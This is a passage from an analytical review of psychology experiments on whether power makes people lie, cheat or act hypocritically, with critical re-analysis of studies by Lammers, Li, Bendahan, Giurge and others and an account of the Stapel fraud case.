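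The reversal is the most striking result in the paper, and it counts against any theory in which power loosens restraint however people got it. But each of the eight groups had only about 13 students, and the experiment reproduced only half of the original pattern. Students with deserved high power were no stricter about other people than students with deserved low power, and their average was slightly more lenient (5.09 against 4.69). In Experiment 4, high-power students had rated someone else's decision to keep the bicycle at only 2.93 on average. The hypocrisy in Experiment 5 therefore came entirely from students' leniency towards themselves, whereas in the previous three experiments it had come mostly from their strictness towards others.

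The experiment also did not measure whether the students felt entitled to break rules. Lammers and colleagues asked them how powerful and how legitimate they had felt, and found that these feelings statistically accounted for the pattern. But those questions were meant to check that the writing task had worked, and the students answered them after judging the bicycle. A student who had just judged herself harshly might remember her position as less deserved. Guilt could also explain the pattern. Writing about undeserved power may remind people of having treated someone unfairly, which would make them stricter with themselves even if entitlement played no part.

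Lammers and colleagues concluded that powerful people take what they want partly because nobody punishes them and partly because they feel entitled to it. But the only experiment that measured cheating did not vary whether power was legitimate, and Experiment 5, the only one that did, measured opinions about a bicycle. A researcher could test whether legitimacy affects cheating by asking people to recall having power they did or did not deserve, then having them roll dice for money in private.

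They also suggested that powerless people could restrain a leader by gossiping about her, because she may lose her authority if she loses her reputation for conscientiousness. Gossip, like the candid feedback in Oc and colleagues' dictator game, might affect her conscience or simply act as a penalty.

### Strict about rules until the rules cost something

To explain why powerful people judge others strictly, Lammers and colleagues relied partly on *How power influences moral thinking*, an earlier paper by Lammers and Stapel (2009). It distinguishes rule-based moral thinking, in which someone keeps a promise because it is a promise, from outcome-based moral thinking, in which someone breaks a promise if that would do more good.

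The blog post *Does power influence moral thinking?* reprints the abstract of a paper on five experiments. According to the abstract, thinking about power made people rely more on rules and less on outcomes in the first three experiments. In the fourth, this way of thinking explained the effect of power on their moral decisions. In the fifth, the pattern reversed when following the rules threatened participants' own interests.

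The fifth experiment matters most for honesty. If powerful people cared more about rules in general, they should lie less, since most people are taught a rule against lying. But if they drop rules that work against their interests, they may lie more in private-report tasks, where honesty costs money. The same tendency could explain hypocrisy without a separate theory, since a boss loses nothing by holding her staff to a rule against overclaiming expenses but would lose money by following it herself.

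Later researchers have mostly accepted the link between power and rules. Zheng and Guinote (2022) say that power makes people prefer to apply rules whatever the consequences, citing the 2009 paper and a later one by Gawronski and Brannon. They also report that Fleischmann and colleagues, who estimated different styles of moral thinking separately, found that power increased deliberation and the integration of different considerations as well as attention to rules. So powerful people do not seem to be merely rigid. Science Trends' *Powerful People And Moral Decisions*, a summary by one of the researchers, lists looking for a pragmatic solution among the styles they studied.

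*Does power corrupt the mind?* (2021) distinguishes power over other people from the power to act as one likes, and finds that both lead to more selfish behaviour. It also reports "suggestive evidence" that power over others did so by reducing principled moral reasoning. This need not contradict the 2009 paper, though it seems to point the other way. In research on moral development, principled reasoning usually means reasoning from ideals such as justice, as opposed to following rules because they are the rules. A department head could therefore become keener on the expenses policy while thinking less about whether it is fair.

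### Stapel's fraud

Diederik Stapel, who co-wrote both the hypocrisy paper and the paper on rules, fabricated data for years. In August 2011, three young researchers working under him reported irregularities, and Tilburg University suspended him early the next month. According to Callaway's *Massive Fraud Uncovered in Work by Social Psychologist*, Stapel usually designed an experiment with a colleague or student, offered to have it run through contacts elsewhere, and handed over an invented data file some weeks later. The reliability of any paper he co-wrote therefore depends heavily on who collected the data.

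In autumn 2011, Lammers wrote on his university web page that he had gathered all the data in the articles listed there himself or had personally overseen their collection, for example by students. He said he was unsure about one article and had left it off the page. *All research done by Stapel under scrutiny*, an article in the university's magazine, Univers, compared his list with Stapel's publications and found that one joint article, on power and approach behaviour in existing power relations, was missing. If that comparison was complete, Lammers's statement covered both the hypocrisy paper and the 2009 paper. He told the magazine that he had posted the statement to inform people who knew he had worked with Stapel. By 13 October he had taken it down.

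Callaway reports that Lammers also said he had worked independently of Stapel and had collected all his PhD data himself. The investigators' interim report noted that Lammers's dissertation was not under suspicion and concluded that Stapel had acted alone. Willem Levelt, who chaired the Tilburg committee, said the co-authors had not known what was going on.

Three committees, one for each university where Stapel had worked, published their final report in November 2012. In a letter to *The Psychologist*, Levelt and the other two chairs wrote that the committees had examined 137 publications, established fraud in 55, and found serious evidence of fraud in another 10. More than half fell into neither group, so Stapel's name on a paper does not by itself show that its data are false.

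According to Univers' *Committee Levelt*, the committees kept one list of every publication they had investigated and another of those in which they had established fraud. Inclusion on the second list implied nothing about co-authors' responsibility. An appendix to the final report by the Levelt, Noort and Drenth Committees (2012) lists the publications they examined and their findings. According to a second-hand account, Lammers has said that the committee cleared the hypocrisy paper. The official verdict is in the paper's entry in the appendix, and neither his statement nor the totals can replace it.

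Tilburg University did label its record of a different paper "Not fraudelent" [sic]. Stapel co-wrote that paper, Lammers, Stoker and colleagues' *Power increases infidelity among men and women* (2011), and the note applies only to it.

The chairs' letter also reports that most of the publications Stapel co-wrote contained malpractice short of fraud, including selective handling of data and bias towards confirming the hypothesis. It names no individual papers, so it does not show that either of these two has such faults. The mismatched degrees of freedom in the hypocrisy paper are not evidence of fraud, since honest researchers also make such mistakes.

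### Later tests

Even if every number in the hypocrisy paper is genuine, it is a little surprising that such small experiments kept working. Francis (2014), in *The frequency of excess success for articles in Psychological Science*, tested 44 articles that the same journal had published between 2009 and 2012. In 36 of them, the experiments had succeeded more often than their sample and effect sizes would lead one to expect. The usual explanations are that researchers left out failed experiments or tried several analyses until one worked. A later commentary, *Francis's Audit of Multiple-Study Articles in Psychological Science in 2009-2012*, estimated that only about 16% of the results in those articles would replicate. Researchers who wrote one of the articles have objected that the test cannot support such sweeping distrust.

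If the five interactions in the hypocrisy paper show the true effect sizes, a rough version of Francis's calculation gives about a one in five chance that all five would succeed. This counts the speeding result (p = .068) as a success, as Lammers and colleagues did. Francis used a threshold of one in ten, so the interactions alone would not have made him suspicious. Including the follow-up comparisons, many of which have p-values just above or below .05, would lower the chance.

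New data would be more useful than further calculations, but direct replications are hard to find. In 2017, Lammers and different colleagues reused the speeding dilemma and found no overall effect of power. The dice experiment most needs repeating, since it was the only one of the five in which participants could cheat. A better version would have a neutral group and a much larger sample. It would also ask each participant both to judge false claims and to report their own rolls, so that their judgments could be compared with their reports.

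## Cheating and lying in laboratory tasks

Since the dice experiment, researchers have mostly asked when power makes people cheat rather than whether it does, though they disagree about how settled the basic finding is. In *Power can increase but also decrease cheating*, Lamprinakos, Santos and colleagues (2024) write that studies consistently link feeling powerful with cheating, citing the dice result of Lammers and colleagues as an example. In *Cheating to Win or Not to Lose*, Guinote and Kim (2022) call the evidence inconsistent. Both teams looked for a moderator, a condition that determines whether power raises cheating, lowers it or has no effect.

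### Who gains from the lie

Dubois, Rucker and Galinsky (2015) proposed that whether power makes people less honest depends on who benefits. According to *Powerlessness Also Corrupts* (Li, Chen and Hildreth, 2022), they found that people with more power were more likely to cheat for their own gain, while people with less power were more likely to behave unethically when someone else benefited.

If power weakened honesty in general, powerful people should lie more both for themselves and for others. A clerk who alters a date so that a stranger gets a payment is lying as much as one who pads his own expenses. The reversal suggests that power changes how much people care about their own gains and other people's. In the earlier formula, a person lies when the gain G exceeds the expected penalty dL plus the inner cost c. Power could lead people to give G more weight when the gain is their own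 and less when it is someone else's, without changing c.

Lamprinakos and colleagues describe the research a little differently, saying that participants first received power and then adopted a mindset focused on either their own benefit or other people's. The two descriptions aren't equivalent, because a mindset could affect any decision, whereas who receives the money applies only to a particular lie. Part of the research also compared social classes, which is only indirect evidence about power.

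### What people were already thinking

Lamprinakos and colleagues start from self-validation theory, which concerns how much people trust their own thoughts. Feeling powerful makes people confident, and they may mistake that feeling for confidence in whatever they are thinking. A manager who is tempted to inflate her expenses would then feel surer that it is a good idea. If she had been thinking about how shabby it would be, she would feel surer of that instead.

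To test this, they asked 345 online workers to list three positive or three negative thoughts that people might have if they cheated. The workers then did either the high-power or the low-power version of the power recall task. Next, they worked on 20 number puzzles, each a grid of 12 numbers in which two added up to exactly 10. Each solution earned $0.20. After five minutes, an on-screen message said that a glitch had lost the answers and asked the workers to report their own scores. They then did the same with five anagrams, this time for lottery entries.

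The computer had in fact kept the scores, so the researchers could see how much each person overclaimed, which they cannot do with the private-report task. The workers had little reason to fear that anyone would find out. The table gives the average number of solutions the workers claimed but had not found.

| Task | Thoughts listed | High power | Low power | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number puzzles | Positive | 7.04 | 5.76 | +1.28 |
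| Number puzzles | Negative | 2.64 | 4.39 | −1.75 |
| Anagrams | Positive | 1.28 | 1.05 | +0.23 |
| Anagrams | Negative | 0.35 | 0.75 | −0.40 |

In both tasks, the effect of power depended on which thoughts people had listed (p = .020 and p = .023). Power had no significant effect overall. If the four groups were about the same size, the 95% confidence interval for power's average effect on the number puzzles runs from about 1.5 fewer false claims to 1 more. The lack of a noticeable average effect, even with almost no risk of detection, is evidence against a general weakening of commitment. However, everyone had just written a one-sided list, so nobody was thinking about cheating in the ordinary way.

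When Lamprinakos and colleagues combined the tasks, power clearly reduced cheating among people who had listed negative thoughts (p = .03), but the increase among people who had listed positive ones could easily be due to chance (p = .13). For the number puzzles alone, they report a lower p-value for the increase (p = .06) than for the decrease (p = .154), even though the decrease is larger. Recalculating from the means and standard deviations gives roughly the reverse, so the paper probably swapped the two p-values.

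The decrease in actual cheating, which contradicts Lord Acton, is therefore better supported than the increase. Lamprinakos's summary for SPSP, the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, presents both equally firmly.

An earlier experiment in the same paper suggests the opposite. In it, 308 Greek students rated how likely they were to cheat on their partners. Power clearly raised the ratings after positive thoughts (p = .008), but the evidence that it lowered them after negative thoughts was weaker (p = .081). The ratings measured only stated intentions, and a third of the students said they were not in a relationship at the time.

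Lamprinakos and colleagues did not measure how confident people were in their thoughts, because they worried that the question would reveal where the confidence came from. They also did not include a group with neutral power, so either high or low power could have produced the pattern, though they argue that their theory doesn't need such a group. The pattern would also fit Guinote's situated focus theory, if listing the advantages of cheating makes cheating a more prominent goal.

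Self-validation theory predicts these results only when the feeling of power comes after the thoughts. If it comes first, the theory predicts that people will think less. Most executives have their jobs long before they face a particular temptation, so it isn't obvious which prediction applies to them.

### Gains and losses

People generally cheat more to avoid a loss than to make an equal gain. Guinote and Kim suspected that this difference would be smaller for powerful people. They expected people without power to usually be on guard against losses, and powerful people to pursue whichever goal the situation made prominent. They therefore predicted that powerful people would cheat more than others to make a gain, and about as much to avoid a loss.

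They tested 321 working adults in Britain, counting those who supervised other people as powerful and the rest as powerless. Everyone had four minutes to solve six spatial puzzles, three of which were impossible, so anyone who claimed to have solved four or more was lying. Half the participants read that solving four would let them skip a second test lasting 11 minutes. The other half read that they would have to take an extra 11-minute test if they failed to solve four. The two versions described the same stakes in different words.

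Overall, 43% of participants cheated. The supervisors cheated more than the others when the wording described a possible gain (p = .003), with about three times the odds based on the published coefficients. The two groups hardly differed when the wording described a possible loss (p = .86).

Guinote and Kim present this as a sign that powerful people respond flexibly to the situation. But the wording affected people without power more. Their odds of cheating were about 4.3 times as high under the threat of a loss as under the offer of a gain, compared with about 1.5 times for supervisors. The results suggest that people without power cheated mostly when they felt threatened, while supervisors were nearly as willing to cheat in either case.

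Supervisors had no special protection in an anonymous online study, so lighter penalties can't easily explain why they cheated more for gains. Self-selection could explain it, since people who become supervisors may already have been more willing to cheat. Guinote and Kim adjusted for age, gender and education, but other differences may remain. In other experiments, they assigned power at random and found that dominance predicted dishonesty more consistently than power did. They say they ran only one study of framing and have no unpublished failed attempts. They call for a preregistered replication with assigned power.

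### Other people's expectations

Pitesa and Thau (2013) argued in *Compliant sinners, obstinate saints* that power makes people attend to their own preferences and ignore what others expect of them. Power could therefore make an employee more honest if her colleagues would otherwise have corrupted her, or less honest if they would otherwise have restrained her.

One of their four studies measured deception directly. They first gave 260 students a questionnaire on Machiavellianism, the willingness to manipulate others for one's own ends. The students then did the recall task, in high-power and low-power groups but with no neutral group. Next, each student played the head of a division in a tour company. A rival firm had asked how many tours they planned to run, from one to seven, and had promised to match the number. Each student wrote down both the real plan and the number to tell the rival.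 Students could profit most by announcing few tours and running many, and the researchers used the gap between the two numbers to measure the lie. A €50 prize was supposed to go to the student who got the best deal for the company.

Half the students also read that the company prided itself on honesty and that colleagues had ostracised managers who misled the other side in negotiations. All of them expected to discuss their decisions with other students afterwards.

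Among students who had not read about the company's standards, power made no significant difference to lying (p = .41). Power instead changed how much the standards and the students' own character influenced lying. The standards reduced lying about twice as much in the low-power group (a coefficient of −0.59) as in the high-power group (−0.28). Machiavellianism predicted lying in the high-power group (0.47) but hardly at all in the low-power group (0.07).

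The second result supports the view that power amplifies the traits people already have. The first is harder to interpret, because the passage about the company's standards combined a norm with a threat of ostracism. Powerful students may have cared less about the norm or been less afraid of the threat. If the passage had mentioned only the company's pride in its honesty, the result would be more direct evidence about conscience.

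Pitesa and Thau did include a neutral group in another experiment, in which 252 students faced a business dilemma with no right answer. Some first saw invented answers, attributed to other students, that averaged 6 on a seven-point scale. Among those who saw them, the average answer was 4.73 in the high-power group, 5.19 in the neutral group and 5.62 in the low-power group. High power therefore lowered the answers by about as much as low power raised them. The experiment measured conformity rather than dishonesty, but it shows that powerlessness can account for about half of a difference between high-power and low-power groups.

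The researchers also surveyed 312 managers at an airport and found a similar pattern. An ethical culture at work was associated with less misconduct only among managers with a low sense of power, and a strong moral identity only among those with a high sense of power. The managers reported their own misconduct, and the measure combined dishonest acts, such as falsifying a receipt, with other misconduct, such as drinking at work.

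### Bargaining between unequal parties

The two tour companies were equals, but the students differed in how powerful they felt. When one side actually needs the deal more, power also changes what each side can gain from lying.

Suppose a buyer would pay up to €100 for a used bicycle. One seller has another offer of €90, so she can truthfully threaten to sell it elsewhere. A second seller has no other offer and would accept €40. If he invents a €90 offer and the buyer believes him, he could gain as much as €50. The weaker seller has much more reason to bluff, even if he is no less honest than the other. But the stronger seller risks less by lying about the state of the brakes, because she has another offer if she loses this buyer.

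When Lamprinakos and colleagues link power to lying, they cite work by Boles, Croson and Murnighan (2000) on deception in repeated ultimatum bargaining. In an ultimatum game, a proposer offers a way to split a sum of money and a responder accepts or refuses. A refusal leaves both with nothing, so each has some power over the other. If proposers lied more, that might be because of their power or just because they had more to misrepresent. A cleaner experiment would give the strong and weak sides the same private information and the same profit from lying about it, and vary only how badly each side needs a deal.

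Power may also make lying easier. In *People with Power Are Better Liars*, Yap, Lucas and Mehta found that lying was less stressful for people who held power, and that powerful liars resembled people telling the truth in their emotions, thinking, physiology and body language. If so, power lowers c, to the extent that stress is part of the inner cost, and it also lowers d, because a calm liar is harder to catch. They studied how lying affects people rather than how often they lie, but both changes would make lying more attractive in face-to-face bargaining.

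### Lying by the powerless

Li and colleagues studied self-promotional lies, in which people exaggerate their competence or achievements. They expected people with less power to feel less valued at work and to tell more of these lies to compensate. In four studies with 1,492 participants, people with less power told more of them each time, though the difference was sometimes small or uncertain.

In their first study, executives in China who were taking part-time business degrees imagined that they had completed two mergers worth $14 million and were close to completing three more. They then filled in the blanks in a speech about how many deals they had completed and how much revenue these had brought in. About a third exaggerated. Executives who reported less control over resources at work were more likely to overstate the number of deals (p = .014), but the result for revenue was weaker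 (p = .098).

In Li and colleagues' data, the odds of lying were about 67% higher for deals and 41% higher for revenue with each one-point drop in power. Li and colleagues report these increases as 60% and 71%, misreading their odds ratios, which were 0.60 and 0.71 for a one-point rise.

The study was also only correlational, so in the second one they assigned power at random. They asked 164 doctoral students at leading American universities to imagine either having plenty of funding, data, laboratory space and assistants or being short of them all. The students then imagined writing a progress report and had to choose whether to list a paper they planned to submit in two weeks as "work in progress" or, falsely, as "under review". In the low-power group, 43% chose the lie, compared with 28% in the high-power group (p = .048).

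But the students with fewer resources had more to gain. A student whose funding is about to run out has a practical reason to impress the department, whether or not he feels undervalued. The two groups also differed in their control over other people only in whether they could hire assistants, so the experiment resembles a comparison of rich and poor students as much as one of powerful and powerless people.

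The third study manipulated power more convincingly and had a larger sample, 562 employed adults in the United States. Three groups imagined working in a three-person team as the leader, the assistant leader or a support worker, and a fourth group read nothing about their position. The leader controlled the budget and decided whom to hire and fire, while the support worker had no say in either. All participants then imagined a performance review in which their department head asked whether they had recently obtained any contracts. In the scenario, they were close to signing one through an old school friend but had not yet done so.

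Among the support workers, 26% gave the false answer, compared with 20% of the assistant leaders, 15% of the leaders and 20% of a neutral group who had read nothing about their position. Support workers were significantly more likely to lie than leaders (p = .02), but not than the neutral group (p = .16). Because the neutral group fell roughly halfway between the two, the results are consistent with powerlessness making people less honest, power making them more honest, or both.

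The neutral group may also not have been neutral. Li and colleagues report the same average feeling of power for this group and for the leaders, 4.91 out of 7, yet they say the two differed significantly. One of these statements must be wrong. If the means are right, people who read nothing about their position imagined themselves about as powerful as a team leader.

All the lies in these studies were hypothetical. Participants told the researchers what they would say to a department head, so nobody deceived anyone or earned anything by lying. A person who admits on a questionnaire that she would exaggerate is being candid with the researcher. If people who imagine being powerless are more willing to admit small faults, they would look less honest in these studies even if they were not.

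### Does low esteem explain it?

In the third study, participants rated how much they agreed with statements such as "I feel inferior to most of my colleagues". Support workers felt less valued, and this feeling statistically accounted for their greater readiness to lie. However, participants answered these questions after deciding whether to lie, so the decision may have affected how they felt.

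Li and colleagues also tested other possible explanations, including a need for status and the perceived chance of exposure. None explained the difference once the researchers accounted for low esteem. The result for exposure matters because people without power might have thought nobody would bother to check their claims.

The first study fits the explanation less well. Li and colleagues adjusted its results for the executives' social status, which they measured partly by asking how much esteem the executives had from their colleagues. If the powerless lie because they lack esteem, adjusting for status should have removed much of the effect. Perhaps lying depends on how people see themselves, which is closer to what the third study measured.

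The fourth study tried to change the feeling directly. Another 536 employed adults imagined being a leader or a support worker. Half then wrote about why their most important value, such as creativity or friendship, mattered to them. The others wrote about why their least important value might matter to someone else. Psychologists use the first task, called self-affirmation, to remind people of their worth outside the area where they feel threatened.

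Participants rated how likely they were to claim the unsigned contract, from 1 (definitely not) to 6 (definitely). Without self-affirmation, support workers averaged 2.28 and leaders 1.65. With it, the averages were 1.91 and 1.81, so the gap almost disappeared (p = .040 for the change). When participants had to choose between the truth and the lie, support workers again lied more than leaders (27% against 19%), but self-affirmation did not significantly change the gap (p = .94). Li and colleagues suggest that a yes-or-no answer is a less sensitive measure. They may be right, but only one of the two measures supports their explanation, and its p-value is only just below .05.

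### Different lies for different ends

If powerful people cheat more for money and powerless people exaggerate more about their achievements, both findings can be correct. The gain from a lie can be split into money, M, and esteem, E, so that a person lies when

M + E > dL + c.

E was close to zero in the dice experiment, because people don't admire a stranger for rolling a 90, but it is large in a performance review. If power makes people want money more and lack of power makes them want esteem more, powerful people will lie more in the dice experiment and powerless people will lie more in the review, even if both groups are equally averse to lying.

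Li and colleagues support this with research on what people buy and display. People who lack power are willing to pay more for luxury goods, and professors in lower-ranked departments are more likely to put their titles in their email signatures. Inventing a contract could serve the same purpose and would cost less than luxury goods.

However, the scenarios do not separate career gain from gain in esteem. Participants in the third study read that the review was important for their careers, and a support worker has more room for promotion than a team leader, so the powerless may have wanted the promotion rather than the esteem. The self-affirmation result is some evidence against this, since writing about friendship doesn't advance anyone's career, but it is too fragile to settle the question.

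The results still don't fit easily with the idea that power affects honesty only by removing penalties. A support worker whom others can fire would seem to risk more than a team leader by lying to a department head, so if only penalties mattered, he should have been the more honest of the two. He could lie more only if he had more to gain, minded lying less or thought the risk was small, and Li and colleagues found no sign that perceived risk explained why he lied more.

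None of these teams gave the same people a chance to tell both kinds of lie. A direct test would assign power at random, include a neutral group, and let some participants lie privately for money and others lie for public credit but no money. If the two-ends explanation is right, power should increase private lying for money and reduce lying for public credit.

### Which moderators researchers predicted

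Li and colleagues registered their plans for the third and fourth studies before seeing the data, which makes explanations like these easier to believe. The plans covered the comparison between high and low power and the role of low esteem, but included no specific prediction about the neutral or middle group.

The other moderators are less clearly predictions. Pitesa and Thau derived theirs from Guinote's theory, but they published in 2013, when few researchers in the field registered their plans. Guinote and Kim also based a hypothesis on that theory, but they did not register it, and they proposed framing to explain evidence that was already mixed. Lamprinakos and colleagues could draw on a 2012 finding by DeMarree and colleagues that power strengthened whichever goal people had in mind, whether competition or cooperation. But Lamprinakos and colleagues mention no registered plan, and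 they were adding to a list of moderators that already included responsibility, moral identity and who benefits. Dubois and colleagues also qualified an earlier claim, that power increases unethical behaviour, by distinguishing lies for oneself from lies for others.

Self-affirmation is therefore the moderator whose effect was most clearly predicted in advance. The predicted effect appeared on the rating scale but not when people had to choose between the truth and the lie.

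## Experiments that give people real control over others

In most of the experiments on cheating and lying, participants only remembered or imagined having power. Other researchers have let participants decide how much money someone else takes home. This is a stronger test because control over pay lasts until the participant decides, while a memory of power may fade within minutes. Experimenters can also increase this control without mentioning power.

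However, these experiments usually measure selfishness rather than lying. A leader who chooses the option that pays her most may break a rule she had endorsed, but she doesn't lie to anyone.

### Managers with and without power over pay

An early example is Kipnis's *Does Power Corrupt?* (1972), which MacLellan (2013) describes in *Replication of Kipnis' "Does Power Corrupt?"*. Twenty-eight business students supervised workers remotely in a simulated job. Half could raise or cut workers' pay or transfer them, while the others had to rely on persuasion.

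The managers with these powers tried to influence their workers 198 times and relied on persuasion in only 32 of those attempts (16%). The other managers used persuasion every time because they had no other option. The comparison therefore shows that people use the powers they are given, which isn't very surprising.

Managers with power rated their workers lower than managers without power did, and the more often they had tried to influence a worker, the less they valued that worker. When asked about meeting the worker for a coffee or a Coke, 35% of managers with power wanted to, compared with 79% of those without it. Managers without power were almost three times as likely to think that the workers made an effort because they wanted to, while managers with power were more likely to attribute the effort to something external, such as pay.

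This suggests one way that power over pay could weaken a conscience. A manager who believes that her staff work only because she pays them may feel that she owes them little. The inner cost c in the earlier formula would then fall to the extent that it comes from concern for the person wronged. But Kipnis gave the managers no chance to deceive anyone, so he could not show that their low opinion of the workers led to dishonesty.

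The groups were also small, with 14 managers in each, so 35% and 79% correspond to 5 and 11 people. That difference falls just short of significance on an exact test (p = .054). MacLellan found no published replication, and none of the experts he contacted knew of one. In his own small pilot, managers with power used it in only one of 16 attempts. He suggested that norms about managing people might have changed since 1972, but said testing this would need a larger sample.

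MacLellan also worried that business students might be unusually manipulative, citing a study in which they scored higher on Machiavellianism than practising managers. The two larger experiments below also recruited business students, so the same worry applies to them.

### More followers and more ways to profit

In *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone*, Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues (2015) varied power in two ways. Leaders controlled the pay of either one follower or three, and they could choose between either three or four ways of dividing the money.

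They defined corruption as using power for personal gain, against social norms and at the expense of the common good. Their first experiment measured only the gain and the damage to the group. From 478 students at a Swiss business school, they picked 162 leaders at random. By default, a leader received 220 points and each follower 190. A leader with one follower could also choose to

- give up 10 points so that the follower gained 20,
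- gain 50 points while the follower lost 60, or
- gain 150 points while the follower lost 180, if the leader had four options.

With three followers, the selfish options cost the followers the same total, split three ways. The followers always lost 6 points for every 5 the leader gained, so either selfish option reduced the group's total payoff.

The instructions never labeled any option selfish, and each leader saw only one version, so leaders had little reason to guess that the study was about power. To check that the versions differed in power, Bendahan and colleagues asked 90 other students to rate similar versions. The students rated leaders as having more power with three followers than with one, and more still with a fourth option. Leaders earned about $15.60 on average for 15 minutes' work, so the stakes were fairly high.

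According to the statistical model, a leader with one follower and three options had a 39% chance of choosing selfishly. Having three followers instead of one raised this to 61%, having a fourth option raised it to 59%, and having both raised it to 78%.

The second experiment added a norm. Before anyone knew who would lead, all participants said what a responsible leader should do. About 81% chose the default, 16% the generous option and 3% the selfish one, and the experimenters announced the results. The 168 leaders then made 15 decisions in three stages. Every leader began with one follower and three options. Leaders in the high-power group gained two followers in Stage 2 and a very selfish option in Stage 3, while those in the low-power group kept one follower and the same three options throughout.

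The table gives the estimated chance that a leader chose selfishly in all five rounds of a stage.

| Stage | Change for the high-power group | High power | Low power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None yet | 20% | 14% |
| 2 | Two more followers | 25% | 13% |
| 3 | A very selfish option | 39% | 15% |

The low-power leaders hardly changed, so familiarity with the game alone does not explain why the high-power leaders became more selfish. Most of the increase in their selfishness came in Stage 3 (p < .001), when they could now make three times as much from a selfish choice. The increase after they gained followers was smaller and less certain (p = .06).

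Bendahan and colleagues also found that, among leaders who had not endorsed the selfish option beforehand, 47% of those with low power never chose selfishly in Stages 2 and 3, compared with 19% of those with high power. This comes closer to dishonesty than the first experiment did, because the leaders who chose selfishly broke a standard they had stated themselves. It is still moral hypocrisy rather than lying, because they had said what a responsible leader should do but had not promised to do it. Over half of the low-power leaders also broke their own standard at least once.

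Leaders who scored higher on honesty in a personality questionnaire made fewer selfish choices at the start. But Bendahan and colleagues found no sign that honesty reduced the effect of power, and concluded that it did not protect leaders. That conclusion may be too strong. A moderate protective effect could easily go undetected in a sample of 168 leaders, and the more honest leaders may well have still made fewer selfish choices at the end.

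Gaining power increased selfish choices more than twice as much among leaders with high testosterone as among those with low testosterone. Dolan (2018), in *Testosterone increases narcissism and corruption among those with power, study suggests*, reports on later research that linked higher testosterone to entitlement and a willingness to exploit others. These findings fit the view that power amplifies existing traits, though neither experiment assigned testosterone at random.

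### Did the leaders change, or did the offer?

The leaders were anonymous and the followers could not retaliate, so even the leaders with the least power had no punishment to fear. Lighter penalties therefore cannot explain why leaders with more power took more. This leaves two explanations. Power may have made leaders less uncomfortable about taking the money, or the offer may have become more tempting.

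Bendahan and colleagues prefer the first. In a simplified version of their model, a leader who takes x points more than the norm allows gains x but suffers discomfort worth kx, so she takes the extra points if k is less than 1. They did not measure k but assume it falls as power grows, because power shields people from norms and from seeing the harm they do.

In this model, a leader who turns down an extra 50 points should also turn down an extra 150, because her discomfort would triple along with her gain. If she accepts the 150, k must have fallen. But people may also feel a fixed discomfort at breaking a norm, however much they take. If breaking it feels as bad to her as losing 100 points, she will turn down 50 points and accept 150 because the larger gain outweighs that discomfort, even though power hasn't changed her.

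Adding followers leaves the leader's gain at 50 points but divides the loss among more people. A lone follower loses 60 points, whereas each of three followers loses 20. A leader may feel worse about taking a lot from one person than a little from each of three. Bendahan and colleagues acknowledge this, and reply that it is also true outside the laboratory, where a politician who raids the treasury takes very little from each taxpayer. They are right about the politician, but she may find stealing easier because each taxpayer loses so little, even if her conscience is as strong as ever.

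A better experiment would keep one follower on exactly the same terms throughout, while the leader gained other followers and options elsewhere. If she started to take more from the original follower, the reason could not be that taking had become more profitable or less harmful.

### Power over more people and weaker moral reasoning

Laura Giurge and colleagues used almost the same game in *Does power corrupt the mind?* They treated the number of followers as power over others and the number of options as power to enforce one's will. They mainly wanted to know whether either kind changes how people think about moral problems unrelated to the game.

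The leaders first learned how many followers and options they had. Before choosing a payout, they took a test of moral reasoning with three dilemmas, including one about whether a doctor should give a patient in pain an overdose of painkillers. For each dilemma, they rated 12 considerations and picked the four most important. The score is the percentage of importance a person gives to principled considerations rather than to self-interest, approval or existing rules. The average score was 39.

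Leaders with three followers scored about 6 or 7 points lower than leaders with one, roughly half a standard deviation. The number of options did not significantly affect the score. When choosing payouts, leaders with four options were more selfish, but the number of followers had no significant effect.

The table compares the share of leaders who chose a selfish option in the two experiments. The figures for Bendahan and colleagues are estimates from their model, and those for Giurge and colleagues come from simple counts.

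| Followers | Options | Bendahan and colleagues | Giurge and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 39% | 24% |
| 3 | 3 | 61% | 26% |
| 1 | 4 | 59% | 53% |
| 3 | 4 | 78% | 47% |

The experiments found that a fourth option makes selfish choices more common, but their results differ on the effect of having more followers. Among all 149 of Giurge and colleagues' leaders, 36% of those with three followers chose selfishly, compared with 39% of those with one. The 95% confidence interval for this difference runs from about 19 percentage points fewer to 13 more, which excludes the increase of about 20 points that Bendahan and colleagues found. The moral reasoning test may explain why the results differ, because people who have just thought about a dying patient might be more careful about what they take from others.

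The fourth option may have increased selfish choices because 150 points tempted leaders whom 50 did not. About 25% of leaders with three options took the extra 50 points. Among leaders with four options, 29% took the 50 and another 22% took the 150. The share of leaders who chose selfishly therefore rose by about as much as the share who took the new option.

There are several reasons to be cautious about Giurge and colleagues' "suggestive evidence" that having more followers made leaders more selfish indirectly, by weakening their moral reasoning:

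- **The analysis was exploratory.** They first tried a model in which power affected payouts only through moral reasoning, and decided that it did not represent the data well. They found the indirect effect in a model they fitted afterwards.
- **They did not assign moral reasoning at random.** Someone with a strict upbringing might both reason in a more principled way and take less money, without the reasoning affecting the money. In a model that allowed for such shared causes, the link between reasoning and payouts was not significant.
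- **Random assignment of power could not solve this problem.** In principle, researchers can use the number of followers to shift people's reasoning at random and see whether their payouts shift too. Giurge and colleagues say that their manipulations were not strong enough for this.
- **The result was fragile.** When they added controls such as age, gender and education, the indirect effect was no longer significant.

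The selfishness scale is also oddly ordered. It scores the default as 1 and the generous option as 2, so a leader who gives up 10 points for her followers counts as more selfish than one who gives up nothing. This doesn't seem to be a misprint, because Giurge and colleagues report an average of 2.24, which matches this order, and swapping the two scores would give 2.10. Part of the link between principled reasoning and "less selfish" payouts could therefore come from principled leaders who chose the default over the generous option.

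The effect on moral reasoning doesn't have these problems, because it comes from comparing randomly assigned groups. If it holds up, it is better evidence than the payouts that the leaders themselves changed, because a leader gains nothing by giving unprincipled answers about a doctor's dilemma. But moral reasoning is only weakly related to behavior, and the leaders with more followers did not take more.

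### Making leaders answer for their decisions

If powerful people misbehave because nobody holds them accountable, they should behave better when somebody does. *Leader power and self-serving behavior* (Rus, van Knippenberg and van Knippenberg, 2012) reports three studies that tested this. Powerful leaders who were held accountable served themselves less than those who were not. Accountability had a weaker effect on leaders with little power.

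The simplest explanation is that accountability restores the penalties that power had removed. This would also explain why accountability had less effect on leaders with little power, since they probably expected to answer to somebody anyway. Alternatively, these leaders may have been taking less to begin with, so there was less for accountability to reduce.

The result is slightly at odds with approach-inhibition theory. If powerful people pay less attention to threats, as the theory proposes, we might expect them to ignore accountability. Perhaps they overlook only threats that nobody points out, and being told explicitly that they will have to justify themselves is hard to miss.

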